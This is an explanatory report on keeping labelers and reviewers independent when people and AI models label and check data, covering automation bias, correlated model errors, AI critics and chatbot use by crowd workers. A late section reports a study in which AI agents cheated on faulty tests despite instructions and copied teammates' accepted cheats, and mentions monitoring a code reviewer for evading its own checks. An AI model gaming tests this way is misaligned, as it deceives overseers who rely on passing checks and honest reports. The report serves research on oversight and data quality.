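People who review an AI's labels accept many of its mistakes, and two AI models often make the same mistakes as each other. An AI that reviews a person's labels can find errors that a second person would miss, but it may also flag many correct labels. In each arrangement, the two judgments can fail to be independent for a different reason.

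| Labeler | Reviewer | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Person | The person usually sees the AI's label first |
| Person | AI | The AI usually sees the person's label, and a similar AI may have written the answers |
| AI | AI | Both models may have the same blind spots |
| Person | Person | Both may secretly ask the same chatbot |

### An AI labels and a person reviews

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

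Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These workers rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, as you would expect if people avoid extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for workers who only had to click "incorrect". This small difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

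More than half of the scored figures were wrong, so missed errors counted heavily. If only 10% of labels are wrong, false corrections matter much more, so the requirement might even help in a typical dataset. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether each label is right and another supply the corrections. That is more attractive for safety labels, where a missed danger can do serious harm.

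Reviewers were much better at spotting errors they could see than errors they had to understand. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of numbers that broke the rules on what to count. Only 21% of workers accepted one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

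About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They also rejected more correct figures, so they might not be the most accurate on data with fewer errors. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% had no effect, but it was worth an average of only 7.5 pence per worker.

Every worker saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether suggestions made people less accurate. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included people who worked without AI help. Its 410 annotators answered questions with more than one reasonable answer. Those who saw an AI's suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. They were more confident than the others but no faster.

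The AI also scored better when the researchers graded it against labels that people had made with its help. A project that uses reviewed labels to decide whether its AI labeler is reliable could therefore be partly comparing the AI with itself. In preference data, the AI's taste could replace the users' taste, just as a reviewer's can.

Human checks of AI-generated data can miss many errors. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, generated the MALLS dataset, which pairs English sentences with translations into formal logic. Its creators described 1,000 of the pairs as human-checked. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) examined the first 100 of those and found that 42 of the translations were wrong. The original check may have fixed many other errors.

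### Looking without seeing

Reviewers may become less attentive when the AI is nearly always right. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while the others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with the defects it found marked in red. The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 images but missed five defects in the last 80.

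People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Yet they spent just as long on each board and uncovered just as much of it. The researchers suggest that they looked at the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a labeling project can't rely on timing its reviewers to detect this problem. It would need to plant errors and check whether the reviewers catch them.

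Loafing is one explanation, and the low-prevalence effect described earlier is another. People working alone had 96 defects to find over the whole session, while people working after the robot had only five that it hadn't already marked, all near the end. The evidence is also modest, because the reported *p* value is 0.029, but the same test statistic would give about 0.07 in a test that allowed for a difference in either direction.

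Beck and colleagues found no such effect when the first three suggestions were all correct. Three correct answers may be too few to make a reviewer complacent.

### Making the reviewer choose

Kaleidoscope, a tool from Singapore's government technology agency for evaluating AI applications, requires reviewers to select a label themselves from the full list of options, a rule intended to reduce this kind of deference. Reviewers see the AI's suggested label and the passages it relates to, but they have no "approve" button (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026, *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*).

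This makes agreeing with the AI about as much work as disagreeing, whereas workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment had to supply corrections and could save effort by accepting the figure. Under this rule, a reviewer can still copy the suggested label with one click, and seeing that label can still anchor their judgment. The three-week pilot had eight users and produced about 40 reviewed outputs, and it didn't compare the rule with ordinary approval.

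Kaleidoscope then uses the reviewed labels to choose which AI judges to trust. It creates three judges for each criterion and counts only those that agree well enough with the human labels. If reviewers have been copying the AI's suggestions, a bad judge could pass this test. Hiding the suggestion on a random share of items would show how much the suggestions influence reviewers.

Showing reviewers more of the AI's reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with help from an AI assistant, on items where the AI was relatively unsure. They relied on it too much when they saw its verdict with either its evidence and reasoning or its confidence. Showing them two contrasting AI judgments seemed to reduce the problem. A labeling project could similarly show the best case for each answer and leave out the AI's verdict.

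### A person labels and an AI reviews

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired or want to please a colleague, so it may catch different errors from a human one. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, the best-known early example, to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist. People who started from its critiques raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone and wrote more thorough reviews than people without help.

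The team then tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first labeler had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

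The 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, so it doesn't mean CriticGPT found four times as many errors. If it flagged a quarter of all the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same share that an unaided second person found, but people would have had to review only a quarter as many answers. The critique may also have persuaded some people to lower a rating that was right.

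AI reviewers can be much worse at other kinds of checking. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted from ten documents. The AI approved nine of the ten wrong publication dates. It also missed a swap of two columns and some of the rows that put wrong entries in 40 cells. For two passages of random text, it cited page numbers where the text supposedly appeared. Newer models probably do better, but it is still worth testing an AI reviewer with planted errors before trusting it, and a page reference doesn't prove that it checked.

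Brunello and colleagues got better results from Gemma 4, a Google model, as a reviewer of logic translations. In FOLIO, a dataset with errors in 42.5% of its items, Gemma marked only about 3% of the correct translations as wrong. People then reviewed the items Gemma had flagged as doubtful first, and the labels reached 90% accuracy after they had reviewed about 20% of the dataset. In random order, they would have had to review more than 76% of it to reach the same accuracy.

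Accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points, but human review of 20% of the items can account for at most 20 of those points. At least 12 points must therefore have come from translation corrections that Gemma proposed and nobody checked. This worked well in a dataset with so many errors, but unchecked corrections would be riskier in a cleaner one.

### When is a false alarm worth it?

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer designed to raise fewer false alarms, even if it misses a few more bugs. They argue that people will stop using a reviewer that is often wrong. Their rule for whether a comment is worth showing can be written as:

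value of a flag = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a wrong preference label is worth $2, checking a flag costs 30 cents, and each false alarm costs another 10 cents in lost trust. A flag is then worth showing if it has at least a 19% chance of being right. If fixing a safety label is worth $20, a 2% chance is enough.

Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments. That is a reasonable sign that the comments were useful, but it doesn't measure the share of errors the reviewer caught, and some of the ignored comments may have been right.

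AI reviewers can raise false alarms far more often than they miss errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how AI overseers judged correct and flawed work. Without a record of how the work was done, they missed 1.4% of flawed items and raised false alarms on 39% of correct ones. With a detailed record, they missed no flawed items but raised false alarms on 60% of correct ones. If half of the items are flawed, the detailed record is worth using only when a missed error does at least about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

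Most labeled data has fewer errors than that. In the earlier project with 10,000 labels and 1,000 errors, the overseer would catch 14 more errors with the detailed record but raise 1,890 more false alarms, so a missed error would have to do 135 times as much harm as a false alarm to justify using the record. If the overseer could change labels itself, it would raise the error rate from 10% to about 35%, even without the record. An AI that raises this many false alarms should only choose items for a person to check.

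Simply stating which option each piece of evidence was about reduced false alarms in that study by up to 32 percentage points.

### An AI labels and an AI reviews

Two AI models can work separately and still make the same mistakes. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 labeled chatbot conversations under human supervision. They disagreed on 6% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how often both made the same mistake.

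A second AI can catch some errors. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), an AI critic checked passages that GPT-4o had placed in categories. For one category, it caught 58% of the wrong labels and rejected no correct ones. For another, it caught 84%, but about a fifth of its rejections were mistaken. The researchers wrote the critic's instructions after studying GPT-4o's typical errors, so it might do worse on errors they hadn't anticipated. It also checked only passages that GPT-4o had put in a category, so it couldn't find those that GPT-4o had wrongly left out.

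*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so using better models as both labeler and reviewer may reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to find.

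Using a second model from a different company helps less than it might seem. In Kohli's nine-judge study, described earlier, the most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation. On the preference task, a majority vote of all nine was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single model was right 95.5%.

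In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and examined both the models' answers and their internal activity. By one of the internal measures, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another measure, that share rose slightly.

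Making the models more accurate often helps more than making their errors less correlated. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims will get past both models. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

In the worst cases, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The figure would probably be lower for a good model on ordinary data, because some of these models were very small and false claims were much more common in the tests than wrong labels are in most datasets.

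### Checks that don't need a second opinion

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about two opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this on the same pair share an error. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check proves 6 shared errors and misses the other 4.

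In preference data, an owner could test a model by showing it the same two answers in both orders. If it picks whichever comes first each time, at least one of its choices is wrong. This is a real risk, since all nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards the answer labeled A. But the test won't catch a model that consistently prefers the worse answer.

Ordinary software can avoid the models' shared mistakes. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) used numerical tests to check mathematical statements translated into computer code. In one dataset, the tests flagged 41 statements labeled "correct", and experts found defects in all 41. An AI reader had missed many of the defects the tests found. In another dataset, 8 of 12 flagged statements were defective, and the other four were false alarms caused by mistakes in setting up the test.

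For labels that don't depend on taste, a labeling project can do the same by running code, counting words or looking up dates.

OpenAI's code reviewer is a harder case because it is the same underlying model that writes much of the code. Programmers acted on 46% of its comments on AI-written changes and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. In a test on known problems, it also found a larger share of those in human-written code than of those in AI-written code. It may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code, or the problems in AI-written code may be harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues monitor this gap in case the model learns to evade its own checks.

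### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI labelers that can read one another's work may also copy one another's bad behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

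When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The rejected cheat may not have caused all of this, because elsewhere in the study, 44% of agents with nothing to copy cheated after reading that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

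Timing and the choice of model both affected how often agents cheated. When an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, but 82% did if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it saw a teammate's accepted cheat and no one had posted a warning, it reported the faulty test all 84 times.

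The study suggests a risk with shared records, because a reviewer can reject a bad label and still leave it where other AI labelers will imitate it. The study doesn't measure how often AI labelers cheat, since its agents could pass only by breaking a rule, whereas a labeler can normally pass review by labeling well. It also isn't evidence of collusion between AI labelers and AI reviewers, because the reviewer didn't become more lenient.

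An owner could therefore keep AI labelers from seeing one another's labels, including rejected ones. Starting a new conversation for each batch may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39%. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected work would stop the cheating from spreading.

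### Two people, one chatbot

A labeler and a reviewer who have never met can still lose their independence if both paste the item into the same chatbot. The project would record agreement between two people, but both judgments would come from that chatbot.

The available estimates of how many crowd workers use language models come from 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and text analysis that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In July 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* estimated that about a third of the summaries from 168 workers on Prolific, another platform, were AI-written.

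Both studies used a writing task that chatbots do easily, so the share could be quite different for labelers who only click on A or B. On Prolific, a text classifier flagged 55% of the summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text, and 9% when they hadn't. AI use is harder to detect when a labeler chooses between two answers, because they leave no text to classify and can consult a chatbot on their phone.

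In the earlier example with a 10% error rate, two independent labelers and an adjudicator left 1.9% of labels wrong. Suppose each labeler instead copies the same chatbot on a random 35% of items, and the chatbot also errs 10% of the time. Each labeler's error rate stays at 10%, but the two agree more often. Both copy the chatbot on about 12% of items, and the adjudicator never sees its mistakes there because their labels match. This raises the share of wrong labels to 2.9%. If each labeler copies the chatbot on 70% of items, the share rises to 5.9%.

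To detect people who copy answers from a chatbot, an owner can collect items that popular chatbots get wrong and plant them in the queue. If careful people get 30% of these items wrong, a given one has about a 0.2% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 wrong, while someone who copies a chatbot will usually get that many wrong. Chatbots change often, so the owner would need to check regularly that they still make the same mistakes.
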